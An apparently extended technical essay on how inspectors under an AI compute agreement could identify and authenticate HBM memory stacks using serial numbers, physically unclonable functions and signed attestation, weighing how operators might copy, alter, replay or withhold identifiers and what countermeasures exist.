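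It is unclear how much of this already exists for HBM4. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a proposal for tracing smuggled processors, nacicankaya argues that TSMC almost certainly has an identifier for every chip and an archive of them. nacicankaya infers this from normal industry practice, but TSMC has not confirmed it, and the claim concerns AI chips in general. Even if a base die has an ECID, the host may have no way to read it. That would be easy to fix, at least under the 2015 standard, which leaves 128 of the test port's instruction codes to memory makers. Any maker could use one to report the ECID.

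Who programs the ID also affects who has a record of each die. Texas Instruments programs its own, and a memory maker might do the same with its base dies after the foundry delivers the wafers. The foundry would then have a record of the wafers but perhaps not of individual working dies. For its standard HBM4, Samsung would have both records.

### Identifying and authenticating

A serial number identifies a stack, so inspectors can look up its record on the official list. To authenticate the stack, they would also need proof that the part in front of them is the one on the list. DEVICE_ID doesn't provide that proof because it returns the same value every time and no part of the value is secret. Anyone who has read the number once can repeat it, just as anyone who has seen a car's number plate can copy it.

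A forger can also copy an ECID, however carefully the foundry records it. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) recommends ECIDs for detecting chips with false markings, and physically unclonable functions, which use random variation between chips, for detecting copies. Authentication requires something a forger cannot simply read and reproduce, such as a physical property of this kind or a secret key inside the chip.

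Even a correct serial number passes through several parties' equipment before an inspector sees it. The maker stores it in the stack, the host's circuits read it, and software that the operator controls displays it. The software is the easiest of these for the operator to change. A few lines in a driver (the software that controls the hardware) could replace every true number with one from a list of approved stacks, and the memory would work exactly as before. To rely on the reading, an inspector therefore has to trust the host or bring independent equipment.

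### A relabelled stack

Suppose a dealer removes old stacks from scrapped accelerators and sells them as new, with recently dated paperwork. This is an established trade in other chips. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a sharp rise in recycled chips that sellers rebrand and repackage as new. It cites a 2020 industry survey that found a 154 percent increase in counterfeit chips traded internationally.

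DEVICE_ID works well in this case because the stack still reports its original maker, year and week even if the dealer changes the papers and any outside markings. If the official list records the stack as scrap, inspectors also know which operator to question.

False labelling is only one form of counterfeiting. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) lists seven, including clones and overproduction, in which a factory makes more genuine chips than it should. Serial numbers do little against overproduction because the factory itself assigns them.

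A company with engineers might also try to change the stored number. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) describes ECIDs as susceptible to tampering, while nacicankaya is more optimistic. Fuses cannot be unset, so an attacker can only change 0s to 1s unless they rebuild the circuit with specialised equipment. For example, they could change 0101 to 0111, but not to 0010.

This protection is weaker if the attacker has many stacks to choose from. With random numbers, an average of one fuse in four is already set where the target number needs it unset, so a given stack can be changed to match a given 34-bit target with probability (3/4)^34, or about 1 in 18,000. But an attacker with 1,000 stacks and a list of 1,000 acceptable numbers has a million pairs to try, and more than 50 should work.

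The calculation assumes that the stacks already match in maker, site and date, and that the attacker can still reach the circuit that sets the fuses. Makers can guard against the attack by locking the fuses after the factory test. They could also store the opposite of each bit in a second fuse, so any later change would leave an invalid pair.

### A copied number

A serial number can be copied without changing the original stack. A state that makes its own HBM could give a new stack a registered stack's number, and a company could have its host software report that number. The copied number would pass if the only check is whether it is on the list.

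Sampling is a poor way for inspectors to find serial numbers that appear on more than one stack. Suppose declared sites hold a million stacks and 10,000 numbers each appear on two of them. If inspectors read a share *q* of all stacks, they will see both copies of a given number with probability about *q*². They would have to read about 17,000 stacks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one pair. If 1 percent of the listed stacks were missing instead, a sample of about 300 would give the same chance of noticing.

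Collecting every number at every declared site would therefore make more sense. Each reading takes microseconds and does not interrupt work, so the hosts could do it automatically, but the inspectors would then depend on the hosts' honesty. A repeated serial number would show only that at least one of the two reports was false, and someone would have to examine both stacks to find out which.

A cheat would run the least risk by copying serial numbers from stacks that no longer exist. An operator whose accelerator has failed could destroy its memory, leave the failure unreported, and give the old numbers to undeclared stacks. Comparing serial numbers would not reveal this, because each number would appear only once. It would also miss copies at a hidden site, because inspectors would see only the originals.

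### A host that refuses to answer

An operator could also prevent the serial numbers from being read at all. The 2015 standard allows a host to keep the IEEE 1500 port switched off during normal operation, and even to run the memory without using either of its test ports. An accelerator can so train models at full speed while its memory's serial numbers remain unreadable. The operator might say that the driver lacks the command to read them, and this could well be true.

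HBM also has a direct-access port that lets the memory maker test a stack independently of the host. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021) shows this port in a family of network chips with HBM2 memory. The port connects through the interposer to metal balls on the underside of the package, where the factory can use it for tests. An inspector with the right equipment might be able to read a stack's identity there without going through the host.

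The port's commands, however, differ from maker to maker, so inspectors would need the makers' help. A full set of connections takes 60 pins per stack, and the standard lets package designers bring out fewer. Once the package is on a circuit board, inspectors can use the port only if the board gives access to those pins. The host can also lock the port until the stack loses power. To get around the lock, inspectors would have to restart the machine and reach the port before the host locked it again, probably on a board designed for the purpose.

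If neither port works, inspectors can take the accelerator to a laboratory and open the package, but this is slow and may destroy an expensive machine. An agreement could instead treat a missing response as a violation unless the operator hands over the hardware. The rule would need to allow for accelerators that have actually failed, which would give an operator with something to hide an incentive to falsely report failures.

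## Physically unclonable functions: fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip an identifier that is much harder to copy than a serial number, because the identifier comes from small random differences that the factory cannot control. Even neighbouring chips on the same wafer have transistors that switch at slightly different voltages, and a PUF turns such differences into bits.

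### Challenges and responses

In *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability*, Kim (2021) describes a PUF as a mapping from input parameters, called the challenge, to a device-specific signature, called the response. In a memory PUF, the challenge might be the address of a block of cells, and the response might be the pattern of errors that appears when the memory runs outside its normal limits.

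To be useful, a PUF needs to be reliable, unique and unpredictable. Reliability means that a chip gives nearly the same response to the same challenge every time, despite changes in temperature, voltage and age. Uniqueness means that different chips give clearly different responses to the same challenge. Unpredictability means that someone who knows the responses of other chips, or this chip's responses to other challenges, should do no better than chance at guessing a new response.

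Engineers usually measure the first two with the fractional Hamming distance, the share of bits in which two responses differ. Ideally it is 0 for two readings of the same chip and 50 percent for two different chips, since two random strings agree in half their bits on average. This measure is misleading when a response consists of a few errors among many correct bits. For example, two blocks of 100 cells with one error each, in different places, differ in only 2 percent of their bits although they share no errors. DRAM studies therefore often use the Jaccard index, the number of errors two responses share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for patterns that share no errors to 1 for identical patterns.

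The word "unclonable" adds the claim that nobody can build a second chip with the same responses. No measurement can prove this, but it seems a safe assumption even for a state with its own fabs, which would have to control variation that no factory can control today. However, a cheat may not need a second chip, because a different device that returns the right bits could be enough.

PUFs also differ in how many challenges they accept. Li and Merchant (2026) explain in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* that a weak PUF accepts few challenges, and designers mostly use it to derive a cryptographic key. A strong PUF accepts a very large number, so an inspector can send it a challenge not used in any earlier check and compare the response with one recorded in advance. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to the number of challenges, and a weak PUF can be the more secure of the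 two.

### Circuits for the base die

A logic base die could use SRAM, which most logic chips already contain. An SRAM cell consists mainly of two inverters, each feeding its output to the other. The pair has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1. When the power comes on, a slight mismatch between the transistors pushes the cell toward one state, and for most cells it is the same state every time. The start-up pattern of a few thousand cells is the response.

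The main drawback is that the pattern appears only at power-up. The cells must lose their charge completely first, and an ordinary reset may not cut their power. For a memory stack this is probably acceptable, because the base die could read its pattern each time the accelerator starts.

A ring oscillator can be read at any time. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so its signal keeps switching between 0 and 1, at a speed that depends on the transistors in the loop. A counter compares two oscillators of identical design, and the response bit records which is faster. Heat slows both oscillators, so the comparison cancels much of heat's effect.

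Such a PUF contains less information than the number of comparisons suggests. With 128 oscillators there are 8,128 pairs, but if A is faster than B and B is faster than C, the result for A and C is already known. Together, the comparisons reveal only the order of the oscillators by speed, which contains at most log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits. Uneven manufacturing reduces this further. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which uses ring oscillators on reprogrammable chips, gives the example of a 10-bit PUF that may hold only about 8 bits of randomness.

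### Fingerprints from the DRAM cells

The dies above the base die have other sources of variation. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second.

A retention PUF stops the refresh for a block of cells, waits, and records which cells have lost their data. It needs no new hardware, but it is slow and very sensitive to temperature. Kim found that a 10 °C drop in temperature cut the failure rate about tenfold. Collecting enough failures from a 64-kilobyte block took 13 seconds on average at 70 °C and 126 seconds at 55 °C. During the wait, the controller has to refresh the rest of the memory manually.

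A latency PUF instead reads cells too early. After the memory opens a row, the controller normally waits for the cells' faint signals to grow large enough to read. If the controller waits less time, some cells give the wrong value, and many of the same cells fail each time.

A disturbance PUF uses the bit errors that row-hammer attacks cause. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (2019) presented the first one. This type of PUF would be an awkward choice for HBM4, because HBM4 has a defence against these errors.

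The newest method opens several rows at once. Half hold ones and half hold zeros, so their charges nearly cancel, and small manufacturing differences determine which value each column settles on. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026), an overview of security uses of DRAM, describes this as the current state of the art.

### What experiments have found

Kim's 2018 study of the latency PUF is probably the most thorough DRAM test, covering 223 low-power DRAM chips from all three major makers. Kim cut the wait after opening a row from 18 nanoseconds to 9.8, read an 8-kilobyte block 100 times, and kept only the cells that failed in at least 10 percent of the passes. Each pass takes 256 reads of 32 bytes, and each read takes 3.4 microseconds including bookkeeping, so all the passes should take 100 × 256 × 3.4 microseconds ≈ 87 milliseconds. The measured average was 88.2 milliseconds.

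Wang, Selimis and colleagues studied SRAM in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020). They switched 16 microcontroller boards on and off for two years and collected about 175 million start-up patterns. They worked at Intrinsic-ID, which sells PUF technology, but the experiment is simple and the raw error rates are easy to interpret. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues studied the effect of temperature in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026), using 14 boards of each of two closely related types. They made a reference pattern for every board at 25 °C and compared later readings with it.

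*In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (Başer, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method of opening several rows at once worked on every SK hynix chip tested but on none from the other two makers.

| PUF | Parts tested | Temperature | Two readings of one part | Readings of different parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, two-year test | 16 boards | Room temperature | 2.5% of bits differ at first, 3.0% after two years | 46.8% of bits differ |
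| SRAM, temperature test | 28 boards | 10 to 50 °C | 3.9% to 7.7% of bits differ on average | Not compared here |
| DRAM latency | 223 chips | 55 to 70 °C | Jaccard index of 0.65 or more at 70 °C | Jaccard index below 0.25 |
| DRAM, several rows at once | 112 chips | 50 to 85 °C | Average Jaccard index of 0.89 to 0.95 at 50 °C | Average Jaccard index of 0.02 to 0.04 |

In every comparison of different parts, the gap is wide enough to tell them apart. Bias alone explains why the SRAM test gave 46.8 percent instead of the ideal 50. In that test, 62.7 percent of the cells started as ones, and two independent strings with that bias differ in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 ≈ 46.8 percent of their bits.

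### HBM itself

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a PUF on HBM. Li and Merchant's survey covers 37 PUFs that run on existing hardware, many of them in DRAM but none in HBM. Başer and colleagues have test rigs for HBM2 but report results only for DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs.

There is good evidence that HBM has the variation a physically unclonable function needs. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) found disturbance errors in every row it tested, with error rates that differed between groups of channels. It suggests that this is probably because each group sits on a different DRAM die. *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* (Kwon, Wen and colleagues, 2022) measured retention errors in HBM2. Neither study checked whether the errors could be used to identify one stack among many.

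The errors may also be hard to cause in a finished product. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that a campaign to cause disturbance errors produced none on an Nvidia A100 with HBM2e memory but succeeded on a card with a different type of memory.

The closest test on a current AI accelerator fingerprints the processor rather than the memory. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) had the processor cores of 24 Nvidia H200s race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the cores updated the counter differed from one GPU to the next. A single reading of about 2.9 seconds identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two readings identified it every time. This is encouraging for accelerators, but the same processor would presumably still pass if the memory beside it were replaced.

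### From a noisy response to a stable key

An inspector can match a response to a recorded copy even if some bits are wrong, but every bit of a cryptographic key must be correct. To derive a key from a response, designers use a fuzzy extractor, which recovers the same key from slightly different readings.

1. At enrolment, the chip reads its response *w*.
2. It picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings so different from one another that a few flipped bits cannot turn one into another.
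3. It stores *h* = *w* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ gives 0 wherever two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. This *h* is the helper data.
4. It hashes *c* to produce the key, then erases *w*, *c* and the key.
5. At a later start-up, the chip reads a noisy response *w*′ and computes *w*′ ⊕ *h*. The result is *c* with errors in the same places as the errors in *w*′.
6. The decoder finds the nearest codeword, which is *c* if there are not too many errors, and the same hash gives the same key.

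The simplest code repeats each bit. Suppose the response is 10110 and the random bit is 1, so the codeword is 11111 and the helper data is 01001. If the third cell later flips, the reading is 10010. Combining it with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

Repetition needs many cells to make a key reliable. If 10 percent of bits are wrong, a majority vote over five copies of each bit is wrong 0.86 percent of the time, and a 256-bit key would fail at almost nine start-ups in ten. With 25 copies, it would fail about once in 24,000 start-ups. That takes 6,400 cells, or 800 bytes, which is tiny on a base die. Better codes need fewer cells. A chip can also skip unsteady cells, as *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) demonstrates. Only 1 to 1.7 percent of the remaining bits flipped, few enough for a code that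 corrects one error per block.

Designers can keep the helper data in ordinary storage as long as it reveals nothing useful about the key. If the cells are biased, it does reveal something useful. With 25 copies and the 62.7 percent bias in Wang and colleagues' boards, an attacker who read the helper data could guess that each group of cells contained mostly ones and get each bit of the codeword right about nine times in ten. Designers therefore have to remove the bias first. Wang and colleagues report that existing methods can handle cells that favour one value by up to 75 percent.

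### The chance of a false match

Suppose an inspector compares 256-bit responses directly and accepts up to *t* differing bits. If the bits are independent and unbiased, two unrelated chips pass as the same with probability

P = 2^−256 × Σ C(256, *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *t*.

For a threshold of 20 percent, *t* is 51 and P is about 2 × 10^−23. A register of 50 million stacks has about 1.25 × 10^15 pairs, and the chance of even one match among them is about 3 in 100 million. A genuine chip with an error rate of 10 percent would fail the comparison less than once in a million readings.

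A looser threshold quickly reduces this margin. At 25 percent, P rises to about 2 × 10^−16, and the register would have roughly a one in four chance of containing a matching pair. This would hardly matter when inspectors compare a stack with a single record, but it could matter if they search the whole register for an unlabelled stack. Bias also raises the probability of a false match. With the measured distance of 46.8 percent instead of 50, the probability at the 20 percent threshold is about 10,000 times as high, though still only 3 × 10^−19.

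### Heat, ageing and repair inside a stack

The host heats the stacks beside it, which affects a PUF mainly when the temperature at a later reading differs from the temperature at enrolment. In Zeinzinger and colleagues' tests, the noisier board type averaged 4.2 percent errors at 25 °C and 7.7 percent at 50 °C, and its worst single reading was 11.4 percent. Başer and colleagues enrolled their DRAM patterns at 50 °C and found that the lowest similarity fell with each temperature step up to 85 °C.

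Kim recommends recording reference responses at several temperatures, as do Başer and colleagues. JEDEC requires a temperature sensor in the HBM stack, which could help choose the right reference, although it reports only coarse ranges. Temperature would still be a problem for a retention PUF, because it affects retention errors so strongly that Kwon and colleagues could estimate the temperature of HBM2 channels from the errors. Inspectors could let the machine cool to a steady temperature first, but this would interrupt its work.

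Ageing can make an SRAM start-up pattern less repeatable. When a cell holds a value for a long time, the transistor that is switched on wears, and the cell becomes less likely to start with that value. Over two years, this raised the average error rate only from 2.5 to 3.0 percent, but the boards ran at room temperature and used old 5-volt chips. A 4 nm base die that runs hot for five years could age faster, and only a test on such a die would show whether it does. The chip can slow this ageing by overwriting the start-up pattern as soon as it has read it, which it should also do to keep the pattern secret.

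The same wear can help inspectors spot recycled parts. In *Leveraging SRAM for Counterfeit Detection and Secure 3DIC Integration*, Odom (2025) powers a chip up 100 times, divides its cells into blocks, and measures how much the share of ones varies from block to block. The variation increases with use, so the method can detect a used chip with no earlier record of it, but it cannot identify the individual chip.

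Repairs are a problem mostly for DRAM fingerprints. Memory makers replace faulty rows with spare ones, and a repair after enrolment would map an address to different cells. In Kim's chips, an 8-kilobyte block had four rows. If a repair replaced one row and the other three stayed identical, the Jaccard index would fall from 1 to 0.6. This is lower than any value Kim saw between two 70 °C readings of an intact block, but still far above the 0.25 that separates different blocks. Enrolling several blocks per die would make a mistake unlikely.

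Some DRAM chips also correct single-bit errors internally, which hides part of the pattern. Kim argues that this is manageable because the same errors before correction always leave the same errors after it, and shortening the wait further produces more errors.

An SRAM or ring-oscillator PUF identifies only the base die. If someone put new DRAM dies on a registered base die, it would still give the right response. A DRAM PUF identifies the dies above, and only those it actually samples, so an inspector would have to read cells on all twelve or sixteen. This division could be useful at the factory. TSMC could enrol SK hynix's base dies before they leave the foundry, which would create a list of fingerprints that the memory maker did not write. The DRAM fingerprints would have to wait until the memory maker had made those dies. (Some proposals spread a PUF across the interposer instead, to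 cover the whole package.)

### Modelling attacks

A strong PUF can have a very large number of challenges and still be predictable. In one common design, a signal travels along two paths through a row of switches set by the challenge, and the response bit records which path is faster. With 64 switches there are 2^64 challenges, but the result depends on only about 65 combinations of delays. An attacker who has collected enough challenges and responses can estimate those delays with standard statistical or machine-learning methods, then calculate the remaining responses. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *A 553F2 2-Transistor Amplifier-Based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) with 1.67% Native Instability*, judged that existing strong PUFs were prone to modelling, despite being more secure in theory.

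DRAM has the same problem. Tang, Zhou and colleagues obtained more than 10^32 challenge-response pairs from an array of about 1,000 cells by copying data with retention failures to a second location and letting more failures build up there. But an array that small has few physical properties, so anyone who measured how long each cell held its charge might be able to calculate many of the responses. *FPHammer* (2022) notes that researchers have already modelled a disturbance PUF from pairs exchanged during authentication.

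For a latency PUF, the attacker may not need a model. A 36-gigabyte stack contains about 4.7 million blocks of 8 kilobytes. At 88 milliseconds each, an operator could record every block in less than five days, and the results would take up at most 36 gigabytes. The operator could then send the stack elsewhere and answer the inspectors' challenges from the recordings. Other wait times and temperatures would add challenges, but the operator could measure those too while it has the stack.

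One defense is to keep the responses on the chip. FPHammer's method hides both challenges and fingerprints from the attacker, as does a weak PUF that only feeds a key generator. The base die then has to prove it has the key by signing with it, which takes more circuitry.

Tee and Happel propose a different defence for GPUs. Inspectors would demand answers quickly and hold back some fingerprinting functions, so an operator could not prepare for them all. They would have to run each function on every chip before its sale and keep the results secret. This might work against a company, but Tee and Happel say their method needs repeated attempts to break it before anyone relies on it. Inspectors could also read the PUF with their own equipment, but they would again face the problem of getting access to the stack.

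### Why not just put a random key in fuses?

A maker could burn a random 256-bit key into each base die. The key would be stable from the first day, with no noise and no need for helper data or reference readings at different temperatures. A PUF is more complicated, so it is worth using only if it has some advantage over a burned-in key.

The usual argument for PUFs is that the key does not exist while the power is off. Fuses hold their values permanently, so an attacker can open an unpowered chip and take as long as needed to read them. Li and Merchant regard keys in permanent memory as vulnerable to anyone with physical access. Tee and Happel make the same argument for AI chips, citing published attacks that use focused ion beams and laser microscopes. To steal a PUF key, an attacker has to capture it while the chip is running or measure the cells without disturbing them.

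This advantage is real but limited, because a PUF key must exist somewhere in the chip whenever the chip uses it, and at that moment it is as exposed as any other key. Attacks on running chips are difficult, but a well-funded laboratory can practise on many genuine stacks.

A PUF can also keep the key secret from the factory. If the maker programs fused keys from a list, an employee could copy the list, whereas a PUF key can be generated inside the chip and never leave it. However, a chip with a random number generator could generate its own key and burn it into fuses just as privately, so the PUF's advantage is mainly over keys programmed from a list.

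Neither approach gives much protection against a dishonest maker. A maker that controls enrolment can add a hidden way to read the key. Because the key is an ordinary number, the maker can then copy it into the fuses of an undeclared stack, even if the silicon it came from can't be cloned. The two stacks give equally valid proofs, and an inspector cannot tell from outside which one has the PUF.

Cost gives little reason to choose between SRAM PUFs and fuses. SRAM PUFs are a mature technology, already sold in products by the chip companies Microsemi and NXP, and a few thousand SRAM cells or 256 fuses would be negligible on a base die. Reliability matters more, because if an agreement treated every stack without a valid key as contraband, a PUF that became unreliable with age could put honest operators under suspicion.

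For a new base die, a well-protected fused key therefore seems good enough against smugglers. A PUF is worth adding to protect against companies that can open chips. It could be used to encrypt the fused key, so that a thief would need both.

The case for PUFs is stronger for stacks that already exist. Nobody can add a key to an HBM3E stack in a data centre, but its DRAM cells already vary, and a DRAM PUF needs only a change in how the host controls the memory. It is unclear whether AI accelerators let software make that change. In NVHBM, the controller in the base die could perhaps read the DRAM fingerprint itself.

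### Enrolment at the factory

A PUF response can identify a stack only if someone has recorded which stack it belongs to. The maker or an inspector has to read each stack's response before the stack leaves the factory and enter it in the register. If a key is derived from the response, the register needs only the matching public key or a certificate.

Enrolling every stack looks manageable. If a latency PUF behaved on HBM as it did in Kim's tests, reading ten blocks at four temperatures would take about 3.5 seconds per stack, plus the time to heat and cool it. The references for 50 million stacks would fill about 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Finding someone to trust with the enrolment is harder. Kim assumes a trusted third party, such as the DRAM manufacturer, but under an AI agreement the manufacturer may be the party being checked, so inspectors would need to watch the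 enrolment or run it themselves.

Inspectors could enrol older stacks at declared data centres. They could then tell if an operator swapped the memory, but not where a stack came from or whether it was genuine when enrolled.

Like serial numbers, PUFs cannot help inspectors find a stack that nobody enrolled. If inspectors obtain such a stack, they will find that its response matches no record, but they cannot learn from the response who made the stack, when, or how many others exist.

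## Attestation: a base die that signs for itself

A base die with a secret key can prove its identity by signing a random number from an inspector. Engineers call a signed statement that can be checked remotely an attestation. The procedure is the same whether the key is stored in fuses or comes from a PUF.

No memory maker appears to have announced an HBM base die that can do this. The technique is routine, though, and some network chips in AI data centres already sign statements about themselves.

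### From wafer test to signed reply

The key and the circuits that protect it form the chip's root of trust, the small block of hardware on which its other security claims rest. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data centre chips, describes in detail how a new chip gets its key. Adapted to a base die, the procedure would look like this:

1. While the base dies are still on the wafer, the test equipment asks each one to create a secret. The die draws it from its own random number generator and stores it in fuses in scrambled form, which only the die's hardware can unscramble.
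2. The die computes a private key and a public key from the secret. It repeats the calculation at every start-up and gets the same pair.
3. The die sends out a certificate request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
4. The maker's signing system, a tamper-resistant machine connected to the production line, issues a certificate for that public key and the die's serial number. The maker then locks the die out of manufacturing mode.
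5. Perhaps years later, an inspector sends the stack a fresh 256-bit random number, called a nonce.
6. The die signs the nonce together with its serial number and returns the signature.
7. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's own public key.

The last step usually involves a chain of certificates. The maker keeps its most important key offline and uses it only to certify lesser keys, which then sign the certificates for individual dies. If someone steals a lesser key, the maker can cancel it without replacing everything else.

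The nonce protects against an attacker replaying recorded answers, which is a threat to a latency PUF, because nobody can record the answers to all 2^256 possible nonces. Even if an attacker has recorded a trillion signed replies, the chance that the next nonce matches one of them is about 10^−65.

The procedure is most vulnerable when the maker issues the certificate. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone on the supply line could impersonate the chip and submit their own certificate request. A corrupt employee could get a valid certificate for a key on a laptop, and the laptop could then answer inspectors as if it were a memory stack. The second version of Caliptra adds protection for the request on its way to the signing system. Inspectors would still want to watch this stage or compare the number of certificates with the number of dies.

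### The industry protocol

Device makers already have a standard protocol for these exchanges, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, publishes it. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) describes the exchange between a requester, which asks for proof, and a responder, which provides it. They first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The requester then downloads the responder's certificate chain and sends a challenge with a nonce, and the responder signs its answer.

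SPDM can also carry measurements, which are usually hashes of the firmware and settings on the device. A base die with fixed circuits and no firmware would have little to measure. It could still usefully report whether someone had enabled its debugging functions, since these can give access to the chip's internal state. Caliptra includes that information in its certificates.

The protocol is well established. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard in February. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network chips that support SPDM, including the NVLink 6 chip that connects the company's accelerators. A memory maker could adopt SPDM without inventing anything,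 and inspectors could use largely the same software for memory as for other parts.

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) also lists signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These matter more for a memory stack than for most software, because nobody can replace the signing circuits in a finished die. Caliptra signs its certificates with both a conventional method and a quantum-resistant one, so a forger would have to break both.

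A signed answer is only as reliable as the hardware and software that produce it. DMTF acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect a compromise of either. If someone has copied the key or altered the signing circuit, the inspector still sees a valid reply.

### How much silicon it needs

Published figures suggest that a signing block would fit easily on a base die. Most of these figures come from the designers, and the designs do different jobs.

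Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, lists 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete design, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key storage. At about 0.2 square micrometres per gate, a plausible figure for a 12 nm process, the logic would cover roughly a third of a square millimetre, plus any memory that the count leaves out. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer on the project who put an earlier, smaller version at well under one square millimetre on a 7 nm process. For comparison, Tom's Hardware reports 15 square millimetres for the HBM4 interface circuit from the design company GUC. The whole base die covers more than 100.

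Much smaller designs exist for chiplets, which are dies that work together in one package. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) describes a scheme in which several trusted chiplets check one another and then jointly check the rest. It follows *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025), which relied on a single chiplet for the final decision and added an average of 3.05 percent to the chip area.

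| Design | Published size | Published speed or power | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthenTree | 0.007 mm² at 14 nm | Under 1 microsecond, under 0.26 milliwatts | Designers' calculation from circuit-design software |
| SAFE-SiP | 0.1 mm² | About 1 microsecond | Comparison by Tashdid and colleagues |
| Caliptra, earlier version | Well under 1 mm² at 7 nm | Not given | Project engineer cited by SemiAnalysis |
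| Caliptra 2.1 | 1.64 million gates | Not given | Microsoft |

AuthenTree is so small partly because it uses hashes instead of signatures. Whoever checks a hashed answer needs the same secret as the chip, and anyone with that secret can imitate the chip. AuthenTree handles this by dividing the secret among several chiplets. The problem is harder between rival states, because each would have to trust the other with a list of secrets. With signatures, inspectors need only public keys. AuthenTree also assumes that every chiplet already has a hard-to-copy identity, such as a PUF. For both reasons, its size is a poor guide to the size of a complete signing block.

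Power should not be an obstacle either way, because a base die might sign a few times a day and the signing circuit can be switched off in between.

Commercial products are available too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, which promotes products from the chip company Rambus, recommends a full root of trust in one main chiplet and lighter ones in the others, including memory controllers. The main chiplet accepts or rejects each of the others. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* explains that every die needs protection because an attacker can replace one weak chiplet with a counterfeit that behaves normally. Neither article gives area or power figures.

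In an accelerator, the host would be the main chiplet and each base die would have a light root of trust. This arrangement suits a company that wants to protect its own machines. An inspector would want more than the result of the host's check, because the host belongs to the party under inspection. The host should therefore pass on the base die's signed response unchanged, so the inspector can verify it independently.

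### A path for the messages

Messages to a standard HBM stack normally have to pass through the host. A memory maker could send them over the IEEE 1500 port, using a few of the instruction codes left free in the 2015 JEDEC text. One instruction would write the nonce into the base die, another would show whether the signature was ready, and a third would read out the signature.

The port is fast enough to carry the nonce and the signature. At 50 million bits a second, a 256-bit nonce takes about 5 microseconds to send, and a conventional 768-bit signature takes about 15 microseconds to read. The larger of Caliptra's quantum-resistant signatures is 4,627 bytes and would take about 0.74 milliseconds. The certificate doesn't have to pass through the port, because inspectors could keep a copy in the register under the stack's serial number.

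Existing stacks would not support the new instructions. JEDEC requires them to treat an unknown instruction as a bypass, so the inspector would get the nonce back unchanged, one clock tick later. A dishonest operator could make a newer stack appear to do the same, so inspectors would need to know from the register which stacks can sign.

The host's designer would also have to let the messages through. The operator would then have much less control over the result than with a plain serial number, because an operator who lacks a stack's key cannot produce a valid signature for it by changing the driver.

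Custom HBM offers more room for attestation. Synopsys' *UCIe Use Cases for Memory Applications in AI and HPC Systems* describes a design that replaces the JEDEC interface with UCIe, an open standard for links between chiplets. Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* explains that UCIe now includes an optional management network. A separate management link with four contacts carries 800 million bits a second in each direction, 16 times as much as the IEEE 1500 port. A bridge can connect the network to ordinary interfaces on the outside of the package, such as the slow bus that servers use for temperature readings.

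The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) listed SPDM among a chiplet's management functions, so an inspector might be able to reach the base die without the accelerator's main driver. The operator would still control the server around it, and designers can leave out UCIe's management network. NVHBM uses Nvidia's own link, so it would not automatically include that network.

### Silence, delay and relaying

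An operator who cannot forge an answer can still block it. Security standards for data centres mostly ignore this problem. DMTF's threat model excludes crashes and halts, since a server's owner normally wants it to work. Under an AI agreement, the owner may prefer to give no answer. If the agreement treats a missing answer as a violation, it has to set a deadline, which should be short. If operators have a week to reply, they can fly a stack from a hidden site back to where it is supposed to be and have it sign there.

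A deadline of a few seconds prevents this but not relaying. If an operator has moved a registered stack to a hidden data centre, a program at the declared site can forward the inspector's nonce to the stack over the internet and return the stack's signature. The reply is genuine and fresh, but it doesn't show where the stack is.

Server makers face a similar attack on the trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that records hashes of a server's start-up software. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, covers attackers who insert a device on the wires between the processor and the TPM. The draft calls this device an interposer, but it is unrelated to the interposer inside an AI chip package. The attacker can send the processor's true records to a different TPM and false ones to the real TPM.

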